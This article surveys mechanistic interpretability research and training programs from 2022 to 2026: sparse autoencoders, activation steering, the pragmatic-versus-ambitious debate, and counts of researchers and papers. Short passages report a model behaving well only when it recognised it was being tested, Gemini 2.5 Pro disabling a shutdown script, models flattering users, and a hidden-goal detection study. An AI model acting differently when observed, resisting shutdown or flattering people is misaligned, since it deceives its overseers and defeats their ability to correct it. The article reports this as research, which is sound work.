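The team mainly studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They ran a model on ordinary text and saved its residual stream at one layer. In the smaller model, each of these vectors $x$ has 512 numbers. The autoencoder has a dictionary of feature directions $f_k$, often twice as many as there are numbers in $x$, and calculates how active each feature is:

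$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

The rows of the matrix $M$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the active features:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_k c_k f_k$$

Training reduces the sum of two penalties:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The loss is the squared error of the copy plus an activity penalty, which is the total activity of all the features multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.00086, a value the team used, a copy with an error of 0.020 and a total activity of 30 has a loss of 0.0458. A less accurate copy, with an error of 0.030 but a total activity of only 10, has a loss of 0.0386, so training favors it. The activity penalty therefore leaves most features at zero on any given token.

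The team used a method from OpenAI to test whether the features were interpretable. GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Scores were uneven across the first five features in one dictionary. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, but one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that its description did not correctly predict when it was active.

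On average, the features scored higher than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in early layers but had almost disappeared by the last layer. The scoring method may be partly responsible, since features in late layers are often easier to explain by what they make the model output next.

Cunningham and colleagues also returned to the indirect object task. They swapped in feature activations from a sentence with a different name, using the ACDC algorithm to choose which features to swap first. Changing the model's answer took fewer swaps with these features than with directions from principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data. In a smaller test, they found a feature that responds to apostrophes. As expected, removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s".

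The reconstructions lost a lot of information. When the team replaced layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40. The method also worked less well on MLP layers, where many features never became active.

A training run took less than an hour on one data-centre GPU, so other small teams could easily take up the method. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of an overview of AI safety research, estimates that this line of work grew to involve the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people, and lists several critiques of the method.

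### One attention head in GPT-2 small

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues set out to explain everything a single attention head does. They thank the summer 2023 MATS cohort for funding and mentoring, and Nanda was the main supervisor. Of the three trainees, McDougall and Conmy were already experienced. The third, Cody Rushing, was an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, and he wrote in *Copy Suppression and SERI MATS 2023* that *Copy Suppression* was his first paper.

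The head, number 7 in layer 10, was one of the negative name movers that had puzzled Wang and colleagues by lowering the logit of the correct name. The trainees found that it more generally suppresses words that earlier parts of the model predict because they have already appeared. Given "All's fair in love and", those earlier parts predict "love" again. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the John and Mary sentences, the same mechanism suppresses the correct answer.

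The weights fit this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. When the team fed the head a prediction of one token, its attention matched that same token most strongly 95.7% of the time.

They then measured how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text they had explained. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression. It could respond only to earlier tokens that the model was strongly predicting, and it could only push those tokens down. The team compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{restricted}}$, with the change from ablating the head's direct effect on the output, $D_{\text{ablated}}$:

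$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

So restricting the head changed the predictions less than a quarter as much as removing its direct effect. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the figure rose to 88.1%.

The finding also partly explains why the indirect object circuit had seemed to repair itself. When researchers remove the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly. The negative heads then have less to suppress, so they push "Mary" down less, which makes up for some of the loss. Two negative heads account for 39% of the repair. The backup heads contribute by a different mechanism, which the team could describe only in outline.

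This is an unusually complete account of one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and it covers ordinary text as well as one kind of sentence. However, the team could not say exactly when the head acts or how strongly. They found signs of copy suppression in other models but did not work out the mechanism there.

### Steering Llama 2

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) presents a way to change a chat model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. MATS says the paper resulted from Nina Rimsky's time in the summer 2023 cohort, where Evan Hubinger mentored her. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a major conference on language processing. Rimsky then joined Anthropic and has since mentored MATS trainees.

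The researcher collects pairs of texts in which one shows a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and the other shows its opposite. The model reads both, and the researcher subtracts one activation from the other at a chosen layer. The average difference over all $N$ pairs is the steering vector:

$$r = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

While the model writes its answer, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activation $v$ at each position after the prompt:

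$$v' = v + \alpha r$$

A positive $\alpha$ encourages the behaviour and a negative one discourages it. An earlier method, Activation Addition, took the difference from a single pair of prompts. Rimsky and her co-authors used hundreds of varied pairs so that accidental differences within any one pair would tend to cancel out.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) when the model refuses and (1, 2) when it complies. The steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). With $\alpha$ at 0.5, an activation of (1, 2) moves to (2, 1.5), halfway to a typical refusal. But if the model was already going to refuse, an activation of (3, 1) moves to (4, 0.5), further than intended. The method adds the same amount however strongly the model already shows the behaviour, so $\alpha$ alone does not determine the result. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major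 limitation.

The original paper showed that the method works on Llama 2 for a range of behaviours, including refusal, and compared it with written instructions and with further training. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) later applied the method to the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, steering one layer at a time. This project is the furthest of the three from circuit research, because it finds a direction that influences whether a model refuses but doesn't explain the computation that produces a refusal.

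### Organisations that alumni founded

MATS said that by January 2026 its alumni had co-founded more than 30 organisations and research teams, and that about 10% of alumni had co-founded one. Several of these work on interpretability or related topics. Jesse Hoogland, who trained under Hubinger, runs Timaeus, which studies how models' internal structure develops during training. A trainee from summer 2024 co-founded Decode Research, which MATS says builds interpretability tools. Others include Simplex and Leap Labs.

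Some former trainees founded organizations in other parts of AI safety. Thomas Larsen, from the summer 2022 cohort, started the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Another co-founded PRISM Eval and built a system there that automatically searches for ways to make models misbehave.

The best-known organization to come out of MATS is probably Apollo Research. Its chief executive, the prize-challenge winner Marius Hobbhahn, was a trainee in winter 2022–23 and says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Founders need to know and trust one another, and he says the program let them see each other's work for months before anyone had to commit.

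## Doubts about sending newcomers into the field, and newer advice, 2023 to 2026

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that too many newcomers to AI safety were choosing interpretability. Segerie taught AI safety classes and later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety. He pointed out that 14 of the 16 final projects in ARENA's latest run were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many people as its other hackathons. Interpretability streams were also among the hardest to get into at MATS, so people tried hard, were turned down and lost motivation. He admitted that he had steered too many students towards the field himself.

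These figures show where newcomers went, but they don't show that newcomers would have done more good elsewhere. To make that case, Segerie had to argue that interpretability was unlikely to deliver what its supporters hoped for, and that people were needed more in other work. Most of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is about the first point. He criticises almost all of the 20 possible benefits on a list by Nanda, who was among those who gave him feedback on the draft. Segerie later reviewed each claim in the post and gave rough odds that he had been right about it.

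### The premises and the replies

Segerie's broadest claim was that anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it. For example, researchers had just found prompts that broke the safety training of leading chat models without needing to understand the models' internals. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers this kind of doubt with cases where interpretability did lead to improvements. One is the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer. Segerie had used the same case against the field, as a sign that interpretability speeds up AI development. In his review, Segerie still thought his broad claim was basically right, though he wasn't confident it would stay right. He could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary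 methods at a practical task outside toy models.

He also doubted that interpretability could predict what future systems would do, because explanations usually came after a behavior had been discovered. Researchers noticed grokking by watching a network's test scores and worked out the trigonometry behind it only later. Segerie thought this claim had held up well.

Many people had gone into the field hoping to catch a model that was deceiving its developers. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability tools, of which only the top two would help with this, and Segerie put the field at level two. There might also be no plan to detect, because a model could behave well under supervision without having planned any betrayal, much as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Segerie thought it would be easier to read the reasoning that models write out before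 they answer. Hubinger replied that the alternatives to interpretability were even harder, since a model need not write its deception down in a legible form.

In his review, Segerie called "out of reach" a little too strong, but noted that the first major demonstrations of deception had come from prompting models and watching their behaviour. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described a later experiment that was more favourable to interpretability. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, then had several teams compete to find it. Most teams succeeded, and the fastest had a sparse autoencoder. But the teams also had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, so part of the task was closer to searching text than to interpreting the model's internals.

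Another hope was to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones. Segerie objected that a feature is not dangerous in itself, since one that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a model that is good at spotting weapons. He was later surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked, and accepted that he might have been wrong about whether such a list was feasible. He still did not see how it would prove a model safe, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

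He had also warned that useful findings might be too dangerous to publish, and that partial understanding could give people false confidence. He withdrew the first warning and mostly kept the second.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, rejected this way of judging research. He wrote that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo saw interpretability as the clearest bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was reason enough to do it. But he accepted that, on Segerie's numbers, junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. He thought this was because no alternative looked as promising to them, and he wanted someone to explain properly why the alternatives were worth doing.

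Segerie agreed that he had not made that case, which is the weakest part of his argument. He named work that he thought was short of people, such as technical research for AI regulation and tests for dangerous abilities, but he mostly asserted its value. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants him three valid general reasons for doubt, but says that a critique this sweeping bears the burden of proving that interpretability fails to help in the vast majority of plausible futures.

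Still, Segerie's conclusion about newcomers fared better than several of his premises. One of his sharpest critics accepted it, and MATS and ARENA were already reducing interpretability's share of their programs or were about to. In his review, Segerie welcomed these reductions.

### Learning on interpretability, then doing something else

Newcomers don't have to stay in the first field they try. McDougall, who had just run ARENA, objected strongly to Segerie's use of its final projects as evidence. He wrote that the projects were meant to give people engineering skills and experience of working in a group, and that the organisers had not originally meant to push for safety projects at all. Many participants picked interpretability because they had spent weeks around people who were doing it. By the end, some were keener on interpretability and others less keen, but their views of technical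 safety research as a whole had improved more uniformly.

Segerie partly agreed. He used interpretability in his own classes because students liked it, and later said that even his unpolished introductions to it held their attention better than carefully prepared sessions on AI risk. He compared interpretability to a honeypot and worried that the people it attracted would stay when they should be doing something else.

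Whether that is a problem depends on how well the skills transfer. In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said they transfer well and gave an example. To design a good activation patching experiment, a researcher has to think about what else could explain the result and change only the thing in question. Choosing a small prompt edit that would distinguish two explanations takes much the same thinking.

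Hobbhahn's career fits this account. He helped solve the two prize challenges about the hidden rules behind trained networks, then founded Apollo Research, which Segerie describes as famous mostly for work outside interpretability. But one example can't settle the question, and someone like him might have learned to test models just as quickly by doing that work directly. The transfer argument also doesn't address applicants who spent months preparing for an interpretability stream and didn't get in.

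### Apollo Research's projects

By the middle of 2024 the old list of 200 problems was a poor guide to the field, and Apollo Research published a replacement of sorts. Its interpretability team had just finished several projects and had more ideas for new ones than it could pursue. The team shared about 45 of them, each with the name of the person who thought of it, and invited readers to get in touch.

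About half of the projects concern sparse dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders. These range from building public benchmarks to investigating whether features in different language models match. Others apply interpretability to particular networks, such as an audio model or a small model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A few redesign networks to be easier to understand, several are mathematical, and three are closer to history or philosophy, including a history of the Human Genome Project for interpretability researchers. The projects don't have difficulty grades or time estimates like Nanda's.

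Two of the projects show how much the demands vary. The first starts from a limitation of sparse autoencoders, whose features can be active or at zero but never negative. Suppose a model stores praise and complaint as opposite ends of one direction. A sparse autoencoder would need two features to capture it, pointing opposite ways. The project is to check whether such pairs exist in language models. For two feature directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the test is their cosine similarity:

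$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. Someone with access to a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 calculated the similarities between its features and posted the results as a comment. Of about 256,000 features, 286 (about 0.1%) had a partner with a similarity below −0.9, and 1,314 (about 0.5%) had one below −0.7, so close opposites were rare in that autoencoder.

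A beginner could repeat this on a public sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Comparing 25,000 features with one another means computing 625 million similarities, which take up about 2.5 gigabytes and are manageable in a free notebook. Someone who can already load the autoencoder could do the calculation in an afternoon, though explaining the result would take longer.

The second project is to fully understand a tiny language model that writes simple children's stories. The researcher finds every rule the model uses, such as "after 'once upon', predict 'a'", writes each one as Python code, and compares the code's predictions with the model's. It is easy to score how well the predictions match, but nobody knows how many rules there are or which technique would find them all.

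A beginner who tries modular subtraction, one of Nanda's A problems from 2022, has a published analysis to adapt, knows the right answer for every input, and can guess in advance that one sign in a formula will flip. Apollo's first project is at least as easy to begin if someone else has trained the autoencoder, but its second could take an experienced team months. Nanda graded his problems by difficulty, whereas a newcomer would have to judge the difficulty of Apollo's projects alone.

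### A review written for the whole field

Nanda's list offered problems that a person could try right away. The review by Sharkey and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, has a similar title but covers what the field should work on if it wants to monitor AI systems, control them, predict their behaviour or learn from them. Apollo Research compiled it for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, from the views of about 30 researchers at 18 organisations.

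Its problems are correspondingly large. One is that nobody has a sound theory of how to divide a network into parts. Neurons, attention heads and whole layers are all poor units, and the methods that replace them lack solid foundations. Other problems include how to check an explanation, how to predict what a model will do in new situations, and how to make technical results useful to governments.

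A beginner could sensibly take on only a piece of any of these. For example, the review warns that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect. A newcomer could train a probe to recognise true statements, then test it on true statements that sound unlikely and false ones that sound familiar. If its accuracy drops sharply, the probe was probably detecting familiarity rather than truth. This project would take a few days, but readers have to come up with it themselves.

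In 2025, Nanda recommended the review to beginners as a quick overview of the field. He also warned them not to defer to it too much, because opinionated people had written their own sections.

Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's mechanisms if they can use that knowledge to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Later that year, Nanda's team began judging nearly all its work by its practical results.

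### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, called a North Star. They should then find a proxy task, which is something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards solving that problem. They should try the simplest method that might work, and move to a more complicated one only if it fails.

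The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0% of the time in safety tests, but researchers found that it behaved well because it was good at recognising tests. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when someone is testing them. The proxy task is to suppress a current model's awareness of being tested and see what changes.

Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations on a prompt saying it was in a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt saying it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the resulting "this is a test" direction from the model's activations while it worked, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Rimsky and her colleagues had steered Llama 2 in the same way, but with hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement,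 Nanda called Anthropic's method incredibly stupid and the work really impactful. Sparse autoencoders, in which the field had invested years, did no better than this method.

The 8% needs careful interpretation because the vector might have represented something related to misbehaviour as well as test awareness. If so, it would have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team mentions this possibility but doubts that it happened here.

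The team gave several reasons for changing course. Models had become more interesting to study, since some now deceive, cheat on tasks or try to avoid being shut down. The team was also disappointed by progress towards full understanding. Even removing a component to see what it does gives unclear results when other components compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small had shown. Many established techniques work poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. The team also felt that it had learned little in its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders, when it mostly tried to make their reconstructions more accurate without knowing how accurate they needed to be.

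A study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what trying the simple thing first can mean. The model had a series of maths problems to solve and a warning that it would be shut down partway through. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown came first. They added a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority, and the model complied every time. They never needed to look at its activations. (Another group found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.)

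Segerie said in 2023 that most things people wanted from interpretability were easier to do without it. By 2025, the team running one of the largest interpretability groups was starting each project by checking whether this was true.

The new approach still lets a researcher explore freely in a promising setting, but with a deadline, ideally about two weeks. The researcher should then look for a test that the findings could pass or fail. Two MATS trainees, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, worked roughly this way when they compared a model trained to reason step by step with the ordinary model it came from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The biggest differences fell at the start of a few sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its earlier steps. When they gave the ordinary model the word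 "Wait", it carried on quite well, so it may already have been able to backtrack but not to tell when it should.

To test this, they had the ordinary model generate the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. A newcomer could have started this project, since the first step needed little more than running two models on the same text, but knowing what to do with the result took more experience or a supervisor.

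### Those who still want full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI answered within days, giving his personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared testing a model from outside to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each print gives a small clue that can mislead, while a debugger may show at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao also expected future AI to differ a lot from today's, and thought that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

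Gao disputed the idea that ambitious work lacks good feedback. Researchers can measure whether a circuit explains a behaviour, for instance with causal scrubbing. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures, which Gao takes to mean there is plenty of room to improve. He also saw real progress. The indirect object circuit of 2022 used 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 channels, and left out the MLP layers. His team could now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, his team trains new models to be sparse from the start, while the 2022 study examined a model that OpenAI had built for other purposes. Gao thinks it should be possible to extend the method to existing models.

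One commenter replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that without all of it nobody could rule out a hidden structure that undermines the explanation. The commenter asked why the aim shouldn't be called pragmatic if it is only to find a better explanation than before.

In a comment on the DeepMind post, Ngo repeated his old objection that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and would have done worse work if they had accepted only plans with practical benefits within ten years. He named interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him, which is nearly the opposite of Segerie's view. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if every method has to beat simple baselines on a practical task, researchers will publish whatever wins and no longer compete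 on understanding.

The DeepMind team's own example lends this some support. The work on Claude began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who led the work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful during the research. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this, and say his team can allow itself more freedom because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. Few newcomers have such judgement or access.

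Academic researchers outside this debate have reached a position close to Nanda's. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report growing concern that much of the field's work has had no practical effect, and propose judging it by whether it helps people make concrete decisions. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each get something important right and each miss something.

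Neither camp knows how many people are in the other. The DeepMind team thinks most researchers still prefer curiosity-driven basic science, but finds it hard to tell whether full reverse engineering is overcrowded. This matters for advice to newcomers because the team is arguing about where one more researcher would help most, not that the ambitious work should stop. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance of it being a medium one.

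### What beginners were told

In their early guide, Nanda and Smith reassured readers that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need. Nanda was still encouraging in September 2025, but he now gave beginners a timetable. He advised spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, he advised working in sprints of one or two weeks, reviewing each one at the end, and dropping the project unless it was going very well.

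Nanda's list of basics had also changed, though it still included activation patching and linear probes. He said beginners should learn to use a sparse autoencoder but need not train one. They should also learn to investigate a model by talking to it, varying the prompt and reading its reasoning, and he told them not to dismiss this as lacking rigour. For first projects, he suggested extending a published paper, since learning to come up with good ideas takes a long time.

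He still set exercises on GPT-2 small. Three months later, the DeepMind post listed GPT-2 small and toy models among the settings where researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't carry over to modern systems. The team says projects there can be excellent but need a more convincing link to a real problem. The two pieces of advice are compatible if small models are for practice and larger ones for research. But they remove part of the 2022 list's appeal, which was that a beginner's practice problem might also produce a new result.

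The team often recommends that early-stage researchers mix exploration with measurement by choosing a setting that matters, working on a tentative proxy task for a few days and then deciding whether to change it. This takes more judgement than choosing a problem from a spreadsheet. But prompting and simple steering need less computing power than most of the methods they replace, which helps people outside the big companies.

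### What coding agents do to starter projects

Nanda told beginners in September 2025 that language models were already better than them at interpretability, and that they should use the models throughout. That December, Google DeepMind listed investigations carried out by agents for researchers as one of the field's partial successes. An agent can attempt many of the jobs that make up an A problem from 2022, such as building a dataset, running a patching experiment or plotting where heads attend. But someone still has to recognise wrong answers, which beginners find hard.

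A finished starter project is now weaker evidence of the ability of the person who submits it. Replications are the weakest evidence, because models can reproduce well-known results such as the indirect object circuit from memory. A starter project may still be as useful for practice as before, but only if the beginner does the parts that teach something. In his 2025 guide, Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback. Feedback takes minutes or hours for running and debugging experiments, weeks for knowing when to abandon a project, and months for having good ideas. He told beginners to learn the skills with the fastest feedback first. Those are probably also the easiest to hand to an agent, and it isn't clear how people who do that will learn the skills with slower feedback.

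Mentors have begun to adapt. Nanda told beginners to treat every result as false until proven otherwise. He also told them to say that someone else wrote their work when they ask a language model to criticize it, because models tend to flatter users. He now gives applicants to his stream more time for their trial project than he did two years before, but he expects them to use a language model, so he presumably wants them to get much more done.

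MATS as a whole has moved less far. For winter 2027, it still gave people applying for empirical research a long coding assessment.

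## How much of the field's growth the programs and lists explain

A rough calculation suggests that training programs and open-problem lists account for about a fifth of the growth in the number of mechanistic interpretability researchers from 2022 to 2025. The data are poor, and the true share could be anywhere from a few percent to half. Segerie complained in 2023 that too many newcomers were choosing interpretability, and he pointed to ARENA, MATS and the hackathons. But people who go through a program might have joined the field anyway, and the field was also growing for other reasons.

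### Counting researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The estimate rests on a list of organisations and a guess at each one's size, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Some of the apparent doubling probably comes from better searching, because the 2025 list includes organisations missing from the earlier one.

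The author also gave each organisation one main subject. Those under interpretability add up to 122 people:

| Organisation | Founded | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
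| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |

This total leaves out the interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research because those organizations are listed entirely under other headings. It also leaves out most university groups that study language models. But it includes all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers as interpretability staff, although some of them surely work on other things.

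A reader noticed that the author's figures for past years had gone up with each revision, and suggested that the true 2025 figures might be 50–100% higher. That correction would put the number of people in interpretability between 183 and 244. Nanda estimated "a couple of hundred people" in his July 2025 interview with Wiblin.

The 2022 figure is harder to estimate. The three groups in the table that existed by then have 57 people today, but Anthropic's team in particular was surely smaller in 2022. If the field had 20 to 60 full-time researchers in 2022 and 200 to 240 in 2025, it grew by 140 to 220 people.

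### Counting papers

The number of papers grew faster than the number of people in the field, though from a very low starting point. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability". For comparison, *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) counts papers about large language models at 77 computer science conferences.

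| Papers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, five conferences | not given | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| Language models, five conferences | under 340 | 944 | not given | 3,720 |
| All subjects, five conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability", Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | not given |
| "Explainable artificial intelligence", Web of Science | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | not given |
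| Language models, 77 conferences | 2,027 | 3,854 | 7,109 | not given |

At the five conferences, the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability increased nearly eightfold in two years, while the total number of papers increased by about 60%. Their share rose from roughly one paper in 930 to one in 200, so the general growth of AI conferences explains only a little of the increase.

The boom in language models could explain more of the growth. If papers on mechanistic interpretability had only kept pace with papers on language models, there would have been about 51 in 2025, which would account for 38 of the 87 additional papers. The Web of Science figures give a similar result. At the pace of language-model research, three papers in 2022 would have become about 11 in 2024, and the actual number was 23. These calculations start from very small numbers, though. If the keyword search had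 missed seven papers in 2023, the growth at the conferences would have been fivefold instead of nearly eightfold.

Some of the increase also came from people changing where they published. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that most mechanistic interpretability research before mid-2023 appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers, and that some people in AI safety opposed publishing it at all because they feared it would speed up AI development. Someone who posted on LessWrong in 2022 and presented at a conference in 2025 increases the paper count even though they were already in the field.

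### Older work under a new name

A keyword search for "mechanistic interpretability" finds papers that use the term, and more researchers began to use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term to Olah, who wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight important pixels in an image. When he and others turned to language models, specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, were already examining the inside of these models and had been since at least 2016. The NLP specialists had a popular workshop from 2018, and their main conference added a track for this work in 2020.

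Their literature was much larger than the one the new term covered. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) identifies 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024 that used or discussed ways of interpreting NLP models. Many of these explain single decisions and would not count as mechanistic under most definitions. Still, even a small part of this community could change the figures by adopting the label. If 40 of the 100 conference papers in 2025 came from established NLP groups that had recently adopted it, relabelling would explain nearly half of the increase since 2023.

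Saphra and Wiegreffe think researchers had good reason to adopt the label, because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and funders were paying for it. They also show that the label sometimes had little to do with method. In a 2022 guide, Nanda credited activation patching to the ROME paper, but classed the technique as mechanistic and not the paper. NLP researchers had used the technique on neural networks two years before ROME. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort researchers partly by how they entered the field. By their definition, someone who came in through the AI safety community belongs to the mechanistic camp, even if their experiments are the same as an NLP specialist's.

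The label has since come to cover older work as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes scattered research communities coming together under the term, and suggests that work from as early as 1986 can count as part of the field's history.

Keyword searches can also miss relevant work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that many researchers working on related problems don't use the term "mechanistic interpretability", perhaps because they haven't heard of it. A broader search picks up irrelevant papers, since biologists and physicists also write about mechanistic explanations. In PubMed, a medical database, most of the results were about medicine. Missing papers make the field look too small in any one year. If more of these researchers adopt the term each year, the search also overstates the field's growth.

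### Submissions to the workshop

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place in July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Its announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, calls the event a "lagging indicator" of academics' acceptance of the subject. Measuring growth by this workshop therefore misses any growth in the first half of the period.

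Submissions to the mechanistic interpretability workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 for the second workshop in December 2025 and 801 for the third in summer 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the second workshop. That is about three times Nanda's estimate of the number of people in the whole field, so many attendees were probably students or researchers who mainly work on something else.

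The jump to 801 submissions took only seven months, falls outside the period from 2022 to 2025, and is a poor guide to how many people do research. The program chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), found in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* that single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. That is an increase from about 13 papers to roughly 200, more than a quarter of the total growth. One person was the first author of six papers. An AI-text detector flagged more of the writing in papers by single authors and repeat first authors than in the rest. The chairs rejected 59 papers before review for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references.

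Arditi and colleagues found that submissions to the workshop and to the major AI conferences were all growing roughly exponentially. They attribute much of this growth to the expansion of AI research in general, but suspect that AI writing tools also played a significant part. They don't try to separate the two effects.

### How many people the routes trained

MATS, the largest of the routes, had trained 446 people in four years by the time it advertised its summer 2026 program. Only a minority worked on mechanistic interpretability, which accounted for about 20% of projects in summer 2023 and 37% of presentations the following winter. If every cohort's share fell within that range, 89 to 165 MATS trainees worked on it.

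ARENA taught at least 115 people from its second run to the end of 2025, but it doesn't report how many chose interpretability. REMIX was smaller, with 30 to 50 planned places, though everyone there did interpretability research. The effect of the list of 200 problems is the hardest to measure. Its public records show work on at least 23 problems, some by people who were already researchers.

Adding these numbers together would count some people twice. Conmy, for example, took part in both REMIX and MATS. In a hand-built dataset of 647 people from nine AI safety fellowships, 33 of the 218 MATS alumni (15%) had done another fellowship first, and seven had moved directly between ARENA and MATS. Seven is probably too low, since some people may leave a five-week course off their public profile. Even so, most people in MATS seem not to have come through ARENA.

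The dataset's compiler also made a quick estimate of how many fellows still worked in AI safety, and got a figure close to the one MATS reports. One reader was very surprised that it was so high and asked how the compiler had defined working in AI safety. The compiler had no formal definition, but had used AI tools to extract the data and then judged each case by eye.

Another reader asked how many fellows had gone to the companies that build the most advanced models, and whether they worked on safety there. The compiler estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at these companies outside the safety teams. The same reader pointed out that none of this showed what difference the fellowships had made, and that some fellowships might even have moved people away from safety work.

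### What MATS alumni said

In 2024, MATS surveyed all alumni of its first four programs, which ended in summer 2023. Of the 72 people who replied (46%), 78% were working on AI alignment. That includes 29% who described themselves as independent researchers, which can mean anything from running a well-funded project to being between jobs.

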